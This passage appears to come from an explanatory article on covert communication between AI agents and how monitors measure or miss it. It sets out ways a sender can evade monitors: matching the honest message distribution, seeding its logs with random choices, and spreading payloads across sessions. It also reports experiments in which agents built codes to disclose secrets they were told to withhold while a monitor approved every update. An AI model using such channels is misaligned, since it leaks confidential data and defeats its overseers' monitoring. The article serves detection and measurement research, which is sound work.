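Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of sender in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The sender read an incident record and wrote a short message, which a receiver used to work out where to route the incident. The record also contained a private bit that routing did not require. A public rule assigned a 0 or a 1 to every possible text. The sender sampled up to 16 ordinary responses from the model and sent the first whose assigned value matched the private bit.

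Every message was a genuine output of the model, but the selection still left a trace. Honest messages already depended slightly on the private bit, since 18.8% of them stated at least one administrative value that the prompt had told the model to withhold. Selection makes a message that hints at the bit more common if its assigned value agrees with the hint, and rarer if it disagrees. Pandey and colleagues proved that, in a balanced case, the change in the message distribution is proportional to how much honest messages depend on the bit. The hidden channel would therefore be harder to detect if honest messages revealed less about the bit.

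Each monitor's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen message from the hiding sender above a randomly chosen honest one, so a score of 0.5 means guessing.

| Monitor | Selecting sender | Sender that preserves the honest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Text structure, one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| How surprising the text is to the model, one message | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knows the selection rule, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
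| Knows the selection rule, 16 messages together | 0.972 | 0.540 |

The selecting sender passed nearly one bit in every message and left some divergence each time, so a monitor that knew the rule easily detected it across 16 messages. The sender in the last column drew its candidates from other records with the same route, which let it match the honest distribution almost exactly. Its receiver still recovered the private bit 97.7% of the time, which amounts to about 0.84 bits per message. The evidence comes from one small model and 64 synthetic records, with only 64 groups per sender for the 16-message scores, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

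### What a monitor without the model can know

The monitor that knew the selection rule could calculate the probability that the reference model would write each message under each of the 64 possible records. Few real monitors could do this. A company that watches another company's agent has neither the model nor the private prompts. It also cannot estimate the distribution of messages in a given context by counting, because it sees only one message in most contexts.

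A monitor can count features that recur across contexts, such as clause order, length or the order of tool calls, and compare them with a baseline. It can also use a different model in place of the sender's. Reducing messages to features can lower the relative entropy between covert and ordinary messages but never raise it, so a sender that changes only the discarded details goes undetected.

The sender can hide more when the monitor's baseline is imprecise. Suppose the monitor knows only that innocent agents mention the migration first between 78% and 82% of the time, and never learns more. If the true figure is 80%, the sender can lower it to 78% permanently by altering one report in fifteen. This allows about 67,000 altered reports in a million instead of 267, and the payload now grows in proportion to the traffic. The same exception appears in research on radio. *Covert Communication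 with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that a constant rate is possible when the monitor is uncertain how strong the noise is.

A monitor does better if it can keep improving its baseline. If it compares 10,000 suspect reports with 10,000 reports it knows to be clean, random variation in the baseline lets the sender alter about 38 reports instead of 27, but this number still grows only with the square root of the number of reports if both sets grow together. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, Ker (2010) likewise found a similar law for monitors with imperfect knowledge of the cover source.

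A baseline collected from the agent's own past may not be clean. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a transmitter sends random noise whenever it has no message, and loses no capacity by staying hidden. An agent could do the same by tossing a coin for the clause order from its first day in service. Its logs would then show a 50:50 split even before it sent any messages, so comparing its later reports with those logs would reveal no change. The company would have to collect the 80:20 baseline from agents it has other reasons to trust.

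### Pooling evidence across episodes

A monitor that keeps its records can limit the sender more tightly, because it can judge many episodes together. Suppose every message is a status report at the company with 500 episodes a day and 40 messages in each. If the monitor judges each episode separately and then discards the record, the sender only has to stay within 0.02 nats per episode, which allows about 1.7 altered reports per episode and 843 per day. A monitor that pools the day's traffic would see the count shift by 253, against a usual variation of 57. To stay within 0.02 nats for the whole day, the sender would have to stop at 38 altered reports.

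Pooling messages also exposes patterns that no single message shows. Pandey and colleagues give the example of two message bits that are each 0 or 1 equally often. An honest sender chooses them independently, while a hiding sender always makes them equal. Each message looks normal on its own, but a monitor that reads both can tell the senders apart. An agent that keeps leaking a fact that doesn't change, such as one diagnosis, has the same problem, because repeating the same hidden bit creates a pattern. To remain undetected over many episodes, a sender has to make its entire record match the distribution of an honest sender's.

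In practice, the monitor has to know which messages belong together. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* identifies spreading a payload across sessions as a likely way to evade detection. It suggests linking sessions through stable agent identifiers, or running a test that accumulates weak evidence as sessions arrive. If messages are independent and the monitor sees only half of them, the observable divergence halves, and the sender can alter about 1.4 times as many reports at the same risk of detection. Deciding how best to combine the evidence is harder. Ker described spreading a payload and pooling the monitor's results as a game in which neither side has a single best fixed strategy, and in 2010 he listed good pooling strategies among the open problems.

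The same August 2026 paper, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, proposes a "detection-capacity frontier", a hidden bit rate below which no monitor without access to the model does better than chance. Its reported results, including a frontier at roughly one bit per round, are placeholders, not measurements, so they are no evidence of where the threshold lies. The square root law also implies that an imperfect sender has no single threshold, because the threshold falls as the monitor pools more reports. In the clause-order example, it falls from 0.0027 bits per report at 10,000 reports to 0.00027 at a million. For a sender that matches the cover distribution exactly, the threshold stays at the entropy ceiling.

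By Ghanem's definition, access to tools should raise the threshold, not lower it as he expects, because more carriers let the sender spread the same payload more thinly. Four independent carriers, each with the same statistics as clause order, would double the payload the sender can hide, just as four times the traffic would.

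## How is a hidden channel measured?

Entropy ceilings and detection limits describe how much information a sender could pass. An investigator can measure how much a particular pair of agents actually passes by giving the sender a secret and checking how much of it the receiver recovers.

### The decoding test

The investigator draws a secret at random, shows it only to the sender, and lets the agents exchange their usual messages. The receiver then guesses the secret. After many rounds with fresh secrets, the investigator has a table of secrets against guesses. Here is an invented result for four equally likely secrets and 160 trials, in which the receiver guesses correctly 70% of the time:

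| | Guess A | Guess B | Guess C | Guess D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret A | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Secret B | 4 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Secret C | 4 | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| Secret D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28 |

Writing $S$ for the secret, $G$ for the guess and $p(s,g)$ for the share of trials in a cell, the mutual information is

$$I(S;G) = \sum_{s,g} p(s,g)\log_2\frac{p(s,g)}{p(s)\,p(g)}$$

If guesses were unrelated to secrets, each cell would hold 10 trials. The cells for correct guesses hold 2.8 times as many, so each trial in them contributes $\log_2 2.8 = 1.49$ bits. The other cells hold 0.4 times as many, so each trial in them contributes −1.32 bits. With 70% of guesses correct and 30% wrong, the average is 0.64 bits per trial.

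An investigator who only watches real traffic can't build this table, because nobody has recorded which secret the sender held when it sent each message. Pandey and colleagues proved that without this record, a wide range of leakage can be possible even when the auditor knows how often each secret occurs and the exact probability of each message. For example, if the secret is a fair coin toss and the sender uses one of its two messages two thirds of the time, the leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.459 bits. Over two such rounds, the maximum rises to 1.394 bits if the sender sees both secrets in advance, about three times the maximum for one round. The message probabilities determine the leakage only if there is just one possible secret or just one possible message.

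### Fano's inequality and one-guess leakage

Experimenters often publish only the receiver's accuracy. Fano's inequality turns an accuracy into a minimum number of bits. Let $P_e$ be the error rate and $K$ the number of possible secrets. Someone who has seen the guess is still unsure whether it is correct, and if it is wrong, which of the other $K-1$ secrets is the true one. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most

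$$H(S \mid G) \le h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K-1)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes/no event, as before. With $P_e = 0.3$ and $K = 4$, the two terms are 0.88 and 0.48 bits. Four equally likely secrets have 2 bits of entropy, so the guess conveys at least $2 - 1.36 = 0.64$ bits.

The table gave the same figure because the receiver's errors were spread evenly across the wrong secrets, which is the least informative pattern. If each wrong guess were instead the next secret in the list, the same 70% accuracy would amount to 1.12 bits.

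Measuring only accuracy can miss a working channel entirely. In one part of *Despite Instructions*, a sender used weather sentences to stand for the numbers 1 to 4. Receivers expected the numbers to run from clear skies to thunderstorms, and they guessed every secret wrong when the sender's assignment conflicted with that order. But consistent errors still convey information, as with the signal misread 90% of the time. If the receiver always swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, its accuracy is 0%, but the table of secrets against guesses still shows the full 2 bits.

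One-guess leakage uses the same experiment to answer a different question. It compares the receiver's chance of naming the secret in a single try with and without the message:

$$\log_2\frac{0.70}{0.25} = \log_2 2.8 \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information measures how much information gets through on average, so the defender can use it to work out how much the agents could send over many messages with a good code. Multiplying 1.49 bits by the number of messages would give the wrong total. One-guess leakage matters when the receiver will act once on its best guess.

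Mutual information and one-guess leakage can differ greatly for a larger secret, so a low mutual information can hide a high risk that the secret will be guessed. Suppose the secret is a random 20-bit access code. One sender always reveals the first two bits. Another reveals the whole code in one message out of ten and nothing in the others. The mutual information is 2 bits per message in both cases. The first sender raises the chance of guessing the code from about one in a million to four in a million, a one-guess leakage of 2 bits. The second raises it to one in ten, a one-guess leakage of 16.7 bits.

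### Checking that the message carries the information

A high score doesn't by itself show that the message carried the secret. The receiver might have worked it out from the task, or the investigator's random draws might have favoured one answer. *Despite Instructions* used three controls to check for these possibilities in its simulated security incident. The sender knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep this confidential. It wrote an update based on a public report, and the receiver chose a connection to block. The figures below are for ten games between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with 16 checks at the end of each game.

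| What the receiver had | Result | Explanation the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original update and its history with the sender | 98.8% correct | |
| One standard reply for every secret, with history | 27.5% correct | The secret arrives by some other route |
| An update written for a different secret, with history | All 160 guesses named that other secret | The guess doesn't depend on the wording |
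| Original update, no history | 26.2% correct | Anyone could read the secret in the wording |

Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The receiver kept the same history during the first three tests, and the checks did not add to it, so the agents learned nothing from the testing.

Swapping in a message for another secret doesn't always change the wording, because a sender may use one sentence for several secrets. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the sender picked from four supplied sentences, 719 of 720 checks had a message for another secret available, but only 581 of those swaps changed the sentence. In those 581, the receiver named the replacement's secret 74.0% of the time and the true one 7.9% of the time. Including the 138 swaps that left the sentence unchanged would have understated the effect of the wording.

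The history control differs from the other two because a real channel can pass or fail it. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, the code used the initials of adjectives, and the receiver identified 13 of 16 secrets with no history. This shows only that the code did not depend on the agents' shared experience. By contrast, if accuracy stays high when the investigator replaces the message with a standard reply, the information is coming from somewhere other than the message.

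### What the message contains and what the receiver extracts

A receiver's score gives a lower bound on the information the message contains about the secret, because the receiver computes its guess from the message and whatever else it knows, and processing cannot add any. *Despite Instructions* uses $J$ for the accuracy of the actual sender and receiver, and $V$ for the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows how likely the sender is to write each message for each secret. $J$ can never exceed $V$. If the sender uses a different sentence for each of four secrets and the receiver has not yet learned the code, $V$ is 100% while $J$ may be 25%. The one-guess leakage is then 2 bits for the ideal receiver and zero for the real one.

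There is some evidence that a sender's messages can carry more information than the receiver extracts from them. The experimenters took the messages from the end of each game, matched every sentence to the secret it most often stood for, and applied this key to messages from round four. The key decoded those early messages 9.7 percentage points more accurately than the receiver had at the time (95% interval 2.3 to 17.7 points). Most of the advantage came from nine games that ended with perfect accuracy. In those games, the sender had apparently settled on much of its code before the receiver understood it.

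A receiver that learns the code in round twenty may be able to go back through stored logs and read the hidden messages from round four, even though a decoding test in round four would have found much less hidden information. Whether agents do this with their own histories is an open question.

### The steganographic gap

An overseer may care more about how much of a message's information it cannot read than about how much the message conveys in total. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this by comparing the receiver with a "Sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message.

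The measure rests on usable information, which is the improvement in score that a message makes possible. Let $X$ be the task as the models see it, $Y$ the correct answer, $Z$ the message, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of methods available to a given model. If $U_\mathcal{V}$ is the best average score that any of those methods can reach, then

$$I_\mathcal{V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = U_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$$

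An encrypted text contains all the information of the original in Shannon's sense, but its usable information is close to zero for a reader who can't decrypt it. The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalised gap. It is 0 if the message helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

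Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the measure on models that write reasoning notes for themselves, so one model is both sender and receiver. In one experiment, they trained a small model to track a series of coin flips using code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The notes raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. They raised the accuracy of a Sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" by 37 points, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that had learned no code words.

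In another experiment, which was closer to communication between agents, a model wrote summaries of loan applications and encoded the applicant's nationality using one of six codes, such as upper-case or lower-case headings, or the choice between "employment" and "job". Nationality determined the correct decision, while the financial details alone indicated that decision about 70% of the time. The trained receiver was right every time with all six codes. The Sentinel was right between 48% and 74% of the time, which gave gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points.

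However, part of the largest gap was an artefact. The summaries with coded headings were longer and more analytical than those the Sentinel had trained on, and the Sentinel tended to approve every loan. When the experimenters asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. So a weak Sentinel can produce a positive gap even when the sender is hiding nothing. Comparing several Sentinels helps to distinguish a weak Sentinel from a hidden message.

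The gap can also be zero when information gets through. In a third experiment, the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a negative tone and those of the other in a positive tone. The Sentinel and the receiver both used the tone to predict the decision, and each was correct about 88% of the time. A decoding test would count this as leakage, but it isn't steganographic by Anwar and colleagues' definition, because any capable reader can use the tone.

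For the same reason, a gap in percentage points does not convert into a capacity. A thousand bits that are irrelevant to the task produce no gap, even though one decisive bit can produce a large one. However, the method needs no model of innocent text, so it can in principle expose a sender whose messages match the cover distribution perfectly and would pass every statistical test.

The method requires the auditor to replay the message to both models, observe their answers without real-world consequences, and choose a task on which the hidden information affects performance during the test. It also requires the receiver to do its best. A receiver that deliberately performs badly can shrink the gap, although Anwar and colleagues argue that it would have to match its performance to the Sentinel's, which is difficult if it doesn't know which Sentinel the auditor is using.

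Two of their proofs show that a gap of zero can miss hidden information even when all the scores are exact. In the first, the sender encrypts a bit that records whether the correct answer matches a flag in the live system. During an audit without the flag, the bit helps neither model more than a coin toss would. In the live system, the receiver combines the bit with the flag to get the answer. The second proof shows that for any finite list of audit tasks, some hidden message helps with none of them but helps with another task. A longer list still reduces what the sender can hide.

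### Estimation error

A table of results will almost always show some mutual information, even if the receiver guesses at random. Mutual information can't be negative, so any accidental unevenness in the cells pushes the estimate above zero. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the average size of this effect:

$$I_{\text{corrected}} = I_{\text{table}} - \frac{r_{SG} - r_S - r_G + 1}{2N\ln 2}$$

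Here $N$ is the number of trials, and $r_{SG}$, $r_S$ and $r_G$ are the numbers of cells, rows and columns that are not empty. For a full four-by-four table with 160 trials, the correction is $9/(320 \ln 2)$, or about 0.04 bits, which lowers the estimate for the invented table from 0.64 to 0.60 bits. With 16 trials the formula gives a correction of 0.41 bits, but so many cells are empty that the formula is unreliable.

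The 0.04 bits is an average. In about one test in twenty, a receiver that knows nothing about the secrets will produce a table that scores above 0.076 bits over 160 trials. An investigator can check whether a real score could be due to chance by shuffling the secrets among the trials many times and recording how often a shuffled table scores at least as high as the real one.

The correction does not help if the investigator uses the messages themselves in place of the guesses. Agents that write freely may never send the same message twice. Each of the 160 columns then contains one trial, so every message appears to determine its secret, and the estimate is 2 bits whether or not there is a channel. The correction changes this only by adding 0.01 bits. Having a receiver or a separately trained program guess the secret avoids the problem, as long as it is not trained on the trials used for scoring.

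In a small test, sampling error is larger than the bias. An accuracy of 70% in 160 independent trials is compatible with a true accuracy of about 62% to 77%. By Fano's inequality, that range gives a lower bound of between 0.44 and 0.86 bits. The trials may also not be independent. Sixteen checks at the end of one game all use the same learned code, so *Despite Instructions* resampled whole games to calculate its intervals.

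Pooling the games can hide a channel as well. Suppose three pairs out of ten develop a perfect code for four secrets and the other seven guess at random. The average accuracy is 47.5%, for which Fano's inequality gives 0.17 bits. Measured separately, the games average 0.6 bits, because three of them carry 2 bits each. The investigator should estimate each game separately before averaging, even though the smaller tables make each estimate noisier.

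Very large leaks run into a harder limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes $N$ samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They required the bound to be correct with 99% probability whatever the underlying distribution. For $N \ge 50$, such a method will, with at least 96% probability, return no more than

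$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

With 160 samples, this method can certify a leak of at most about 22 bits, which does not restrict a test with four secrets. With a million samples, the limit rises to only 47 bits. Certifying a leak of 128 bits would take more than a billion billion samples.

The reason is a version of the birthday problem. A sample with no repeated values may come from an unlimited set of values, or from a list somewhat longer than the square of the sample size. Repeats are unlikely in both cases, so no method can tell them apart. But the list has limited entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that a popular neural-network estimator needs far fewer samples.

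The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. A decoding test avoids it because the investigator chooses the secrets and so knows their distribution. Suppose the secret is a random 128-bit key and the receiver reproduces it exactly in all ten independent trials. With 95% confidence, the receiver's true success rate is at least 74%. Since the key has 128 bits of entropy, Fano's inequality then gives a leak of at least 94 bits. The limit is still a serious obstacle to measuring how much an agent's messages reveal about everything in its private files, because nobody knows the distribution of that content.

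### Why a failed decoder proves little

Let $M$ again stand for the message and let $K$ now include everything the receiver knew beforehand, such as a key and its history with the sender. For a fresh secret that is independent of $K$, the quantities form a chain:

$$I(S;G) \le I(S;M \mid K) \le C$$

A decoding test estimates the first term, the rate that the tested pair achieved on the tested secret. Apart from estimation error, the result is only a lower bound on the other two terms. A decoder may fail because it lacks the key or the history, or because it ignores the carrier that the sender used. The result can also depend on how long the decoder reasons. When Anwar and colleagues made a Sentinel reason for longer about the notes written with "Sun" and "Moon", it worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

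Strict statistical tests add to the risk of missing a channel. In the security experiment, a game counted as a leak only if the receiver beat chance after a correction for testing ten games at once, which required at least 10 correct answers out of 16. A receiver with a true accuracy of 50% would score below that threshold more than three times out of four. By Fano's inequality, it would still receive at least 0.21 bits per message, or over 4,000 bits a day at the company with 20,000 daily messages.

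The same caution applies to a measured value of zero after a defence, because failed decoding attempts cannot establish an upper bound on $C$, however many there are. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) hides test bits in an agent's outgoing traffic, tries to recover them after filtering, and calculates the mutual information with the Miller–Madow correction. The paper, published by a company that develops the filter, reports zero for every channel that the filter can destroy, but this result covers only fifteen encoding methods and the decoders built for them. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak a bit by choosing whether to send a message.

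## How many bits have language-model agents been shown to pass?

In an experiment that allowed at most two bits per message, agents that had to develop their own code passed just under two while a monitor read every message. Models that were given an encoding rule along with the secret have passed short phrases carrying up to 8.7 bits each. Both figures are far below the ceiling of about 200 bits calculated earlier for a 300-token message, but they are achieved rates, so the channels' capacity could be higher.

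How a channel came about affects what it is evidence of. If researchers supply the code, success shows that models can hide information when told to. If researchers train a code into a model, success shows that training can produce such a code. Only a channel that forms while the agents are working on another task suggests that a company could end up with one unintentionally.

### Channels that formed in use

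The main evidence for this last kind is *Despite Instructions*, which Dineen, Ren and colleagues published in September 2026. In their first experiment, the sender saw a private value from 0 to 3 and chose one of four summaries of the same inspection report. The receiver then guessed the value. The experimenters told the sender that the value was confidential, but the team scored whenever the receiver guessed correctly. After each round, the agents learned only whether they had scored. Each of nine model pairings played 15 games of 24 rounds, with no monitor.

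Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% accuracy in the final checks, which by Fano's inequality means at least 1.63 bits per message. Six of the nine pairings beat chance. Sol could identify Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet gave the same guess on every final check. Sol's accuracy with Sonnet also varied between repetitions, at 49%, 53% and 65% in three separate sets of 30 games, which correspond to minimum leaks of 0.20 to 0.50 bits.

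One bit of feedback per round can be enough for the agents to agree on a codebook because there are few to choose from. Four sentences can stand for four values in 24 ways, so specifying a codebook takes only 4.6 bits. The experimenters calculated that a receiver that systematically ruled out codebooks would average 97% accuracy after eight rounds if the sender never changed its code. The Sol pairs learned more slowly and were at 54% after eight rounds in a set of 20 games. The experimenters then continued each game from that point in two versions, one with feedback and one without. By round 24, accuracy was 87.5% with feedback and only 58% without it.

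The second experiment used the simulated security incident described earlier, in which the sender knows which of four network connections is malicious. The sender wrote its own updates of 12 to 20 words, based on a public report that never changed. A monitor, also a copy of Sol, saw the report and the proposed update, and had instructions to block unsupported claims and anything that looked like disclosure, including coded messages. The receiver was always Sol, while five models served as the sender, each in ten games of 60 rounds with 16 checks at the end.

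The last two columns of this table were calculated from the study's accuracies and do not appear in the study itself. The calculations use Fano's inequality and the formula for one-guess leakage, both applied to four equally likely secrets.

| Sender | Accuracy | Updates delivered | Minimum bits per message | One-guess leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% | 1.88 | 1.98 |
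| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% | about 0 | about 0 |

Luna and Sonnet failed for different reasons. The monitor passed most of Luna's updates, but the receiver found nothing in them. The monitor blocked nine tenths of Sonnet's updates, and each blocked update counted as a wrong answer, which is why Sonnet's accuracy is so far below the 25% expected from guessing. If the receiver had guessed at random whenever an update was blocked, Sonnet's accuracy would have been about 26%.

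The figure of 0.05 bits for Opus is misleading because it averages ten games with very different results. Three of them passed the experimenters' test for a leak. Each of those three had at least 10 correct answers out of 16, which works out to at least 0.45 bits per message.

Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold, since Sol and Terra formed channels reliably and Luna did not. That is plausible, but they tested only five senders, all with the same receiver and monitor. Sonnet's result may reflect what that monitor flagged as much as what Sonnet could do.

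In the successful games, updates for different findings could differ very little. In the first Sol game, one finding always came with the words "the investigation team remains assigned" and another with "the assigned team continues investigating". Some updates added claims that were not in the public report, such as that the logs were already under review. But 228 of the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra neither added claims nor spelled out the name of a connection in the initials of their words. The receiver identified the finding from 220 of these when it had its history and from 63 when it didn't. A monitor that enforced strict accuracy would therefore have left most of the channel intact.

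Even with only its latest eight rounds of history to refer to, the receiver got 95.6% of Sol's final checks right.

### How far the result carries

Sol's result on 160 guesses is also compatible with a true accuracy of 95.6%, which would lower the minimum from 1.88 to 1.67 bits. This assumes the guesses are independent, which they may not be. The uncertainty is small compared with the difference between Sol and Luna.

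At 1.88 bits per message, an episode of 40 messages would carry about 75 bits. Each message still uses only a small part of its capacity, since even a 20-token status line could hold about 13 bits by the earlier estimate. The agents had no reason to send more than two bits per message, because there were only four connections to choose from.

The setting raises a more serious doubt. The agents' instructions forbade disclosure while the score rewarded it, and the same report came up 60 times in a row, so almost nothing varied except the wording. Real agents write about something new in most messages, which should make patterns harder for a receiver to notice.

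In an earlier study in the same paper, the public report varied and the sender had permission to signal, although a monitor tried to block disclosure. A channel formed in all seven games, and the receiver decoded 107 of the 112 final messages; the other five were blocked. So a changing report did not prevent a channel when the sender had permission. In another earlier study, the sender had to keep the value confidential, and a channel formed in only two of 20 games by the same criterion. The confidentiality requirement may explain the difference, but the report, the monitor and the feedback to the sender also differed between the two studies.

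The main experiment therefore shows that a ban and a monitor can fail together, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, a company would have to know how often its own agents have an incentive to pass on information they should withhold, and how long the same pair of agents works together.

### What happens with more than four secrets

Agents appear to have passed more than two bits in some less realistic games in the same paper. These games openly allowed signalling, had no monitor, and gave both agents a full list of 16 or 64 sentences. When Sol played both roles with 64 descriptions of weather, the receiver was right 87.5% of the time before the agents had exchanged anything. After 24 rounds, it was right in all 32 checks. A perfect score with 64 equally likely values corresponds to 6 bits per message. If the checks were independent, this result would establish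 at least 5 bits with 95% confidence.

The agents hardly had to learn this code because both numbered the sentences in the same natural order, from dawn to midnight and from clear skies to storms. Even for 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters, the receiver was right 90.6% of the time at the start. Alphabetical order may have helped, though the strings differed in other ways too.

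When the experimenters gave a fixed sender a code that conflicted with the natural order, the receiver's progress depended on the length of the list. With 16 sentences, its accuracy rose from 3.1% to 68.8% over 24 rounds. With 64 sentences, it was still only 3.1% at the end. The receiver saw all 16 sentences on the shorter list during play, but only 24 of the 64 on the longer one. An arbitrary code for 64 sentences takes 296 bits to specify, and 24 rounds of right-or-wrong feedback provide at most 24 bits.

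This suggests a limit on channels that form in use. Agents can build a small codebook from scratch, but a large one has to come mostly from expectations they already share, or from much richer feedback. Copies of the same model share a great many expectations, so this limit may not protect a company that runs many of them. (In a further game, Sol wrote its own descriptions for 16 values. All four games with feedback ended with perfect accuracy, which is 4 bits per message, while games without feedback averaged 37.5%.)

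### What rewriting did to the channel

Another copy of Sol also rewrote the updates after the monitor had approved them, seeing only the public report and the message. In the first test, it rewrote the final updates of the ten Sol games, and the receiver kept the history it had built from the original wording. In the second, it rewrote every update in three new games, starting with the first round, so the receiver learned only from rewritten text. The last two columns are again calculated from the published results.

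| Test | Correct answers | Minimum bits per message | One-guess leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established code, original wording | 158 of 160 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Established code, rewritten | 72 of 160 (45%) | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Rewritten from the start, pair 1 | 12 of 16 (75%) | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Rewritten from the start, pairs 2 and 3 | 14 of 16 each (87.5%) | 1.26 | 1.81 |

Rewriting an established code lowered the minimum leak by 93%, but one-guess leakage by only 57%. One-guess leakage matters more here because the receiver can block only one connection, and it still has a 45% chance of picking the right one, compared with 25% at random. The 0.14 bits is also only a minimum, and some games may have kept more of their code than others.

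The three pairs that started with rewriting learned more slowly. At round 20, each was behind its matched game without rewriting, and all three matched games ended at 16 out of 16. But the pairs with rewriting did learn, even though nobody told the agents about the rewriter. The sender could see from the receiver's choices which wordings had worked. A test that adds rewriting only at the end will therefore overestimate how much protection rewriting gives when agents work under it every day.

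Three pairs are a very small sample, and each pair's accuracy is uncertain because it rests on only 16 checks. Twelve correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy from 48% to 93%, which corresponds to a minimum leak of 0.17 to 1.5 bits.

It is also unclear what survived the rewriting. The rewriter sometimes changed the facts, for example by describing available logs as under active review. If it did so more often for some updates than for others, the receiver could have learned from the altered facts rather than the wording. Only ten of the 48 checks in the second test had a rewrite that kept to the report and stated the same facts as the original. The receiver got nine of these right, compared with two when it had no history. But it also got six right when a standard reply replaced the message, so these ten checks can't settle the question.

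### Channels with a supplied rule

Two years earlier, models were much worse at hiding messages. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on the separate skills that covert communication requires. GPT-4 could encode and decode text in a standard computer format 92% of the time, but a simple letter-shifting cipher only 54% of the time. It failed at proper encryption every time. Two copies that could not talk beforehand settled on the same simple code in about 56% of attempts and the same complex code in about 16%. Tools make hiding messages easier because software can carry out the steps that a model gets wrong.

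In a test of complete communication, a GPT-4 agent tried to pass a secret word to another agent while hiding it from an overseer. It succeeded about 26% of the time. Earlier tests from OpenAI had a success rate below 10%. The number of bits a word carries depends on how many words it could have been, so these rates cannot be converted into bits leaked per message.

Motwani and colleagues also describe an agent based on GPT-4 that had inside information about a company and instructions not to share it. When a user asked for investment advice, the agent refused to give any based on this information. It stopped refusing once it and the user had background knowledge in common that the overseer supposedly lacked and that could serve as a codebook.

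They concluded that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk for models of that time. The Sol games are evidence against extending this conclusion to current models, because the monitor approved every final update. The rise from 26% to 98.8% doesn't measure progress, though, because the tasks were too different.

More recent work with supplied rules uses larger secrets. Zolkowski and colleagues (ICLR 2026) had models pass hidden phrases of one to four words and at most 20 characters, with and without a supplied code. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reused the phrases and prompt from that study. The sender had to answer an ordinary question, such as a request for advice, and hide the phrase in its answer by a given rule. Another run of the same model then received the question, the answer and the rule, and tried to recover the phrase.

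The experiment covered three models and six rules, with 400 answers for each combination, or 7,200 in total. The receivers recovered 4,821 phrases, about two thirds.

| Model | Phrases recovered, of 2,400 | Best rule, of 400 | Worst rule, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,140 | 395 | 331 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,411 | 345 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1,270 | 330 | 35 |

The experimenters drew the 20-character phrases from a list with only 412 different entries, so each answer could convey at most 8.7 bits about which phrase they had drawn, compared with 94 bits for 20 random letters. If all 412 phrases were equally likely, Gemini's overall accuracy would imply that it conveyed at least 7.3 bits per answer, and GPT-5.4 mini's at least 3.6. The true figures are somewhat lower because some phrases appeared on the list more than once.

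The receivers did not know the list, but they probably did not read every letter either. In another test, Tailor and colleagues altered some of Gemini's answers so that a single letter of the hidden phrase changed. Gemini then returned the altered phrase in only 4 of 58 cases and the original in 44. When they replaced the whole phrase with another, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. The receiver apparently fills in the most likely phrase from an imperfect reading. It could not guess a random encryption key this way, so the key would probably arrive with errors.

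Some failures came from the sender and others from the receiver. Under the rule it handled worst, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 337 of 400 answers too short to hold the phrase. Receivers also missed the phrase in 168 answers where a checking program found it. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. On a different set of 72 texts, instructions on where and how to look raised Claude's score from 5 to 57. A stronger or better-informed receiver can therefore recover several times as much from the same messages.

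The checking program also had gaps. In 706 answers, it found the phrase only after the researchers expanded its search to include patterns not in the rules, and 675 of these answers came from Gemini. It found no explanation for another 946 recovered phrases.

Recovering a hidden phrase is of little use to the agents if the answer looks suspicious. For many combinations, but not all, a monitor that saw only the question and the answer rated answers with hidden phrases as more suspicious than ordinary ones. With one rule, Gemini recovered 95% of the phrases, yet the monitor rated an answer with a hidden phrase as more suspicious than an ordinary one only about a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. The ordinary answers did not always respond to the same questions, so this doesn't prove that the hidden phrases were undetectable. The rule was also slow, needing at least 23 sentences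 for a phrase of 12 letters.

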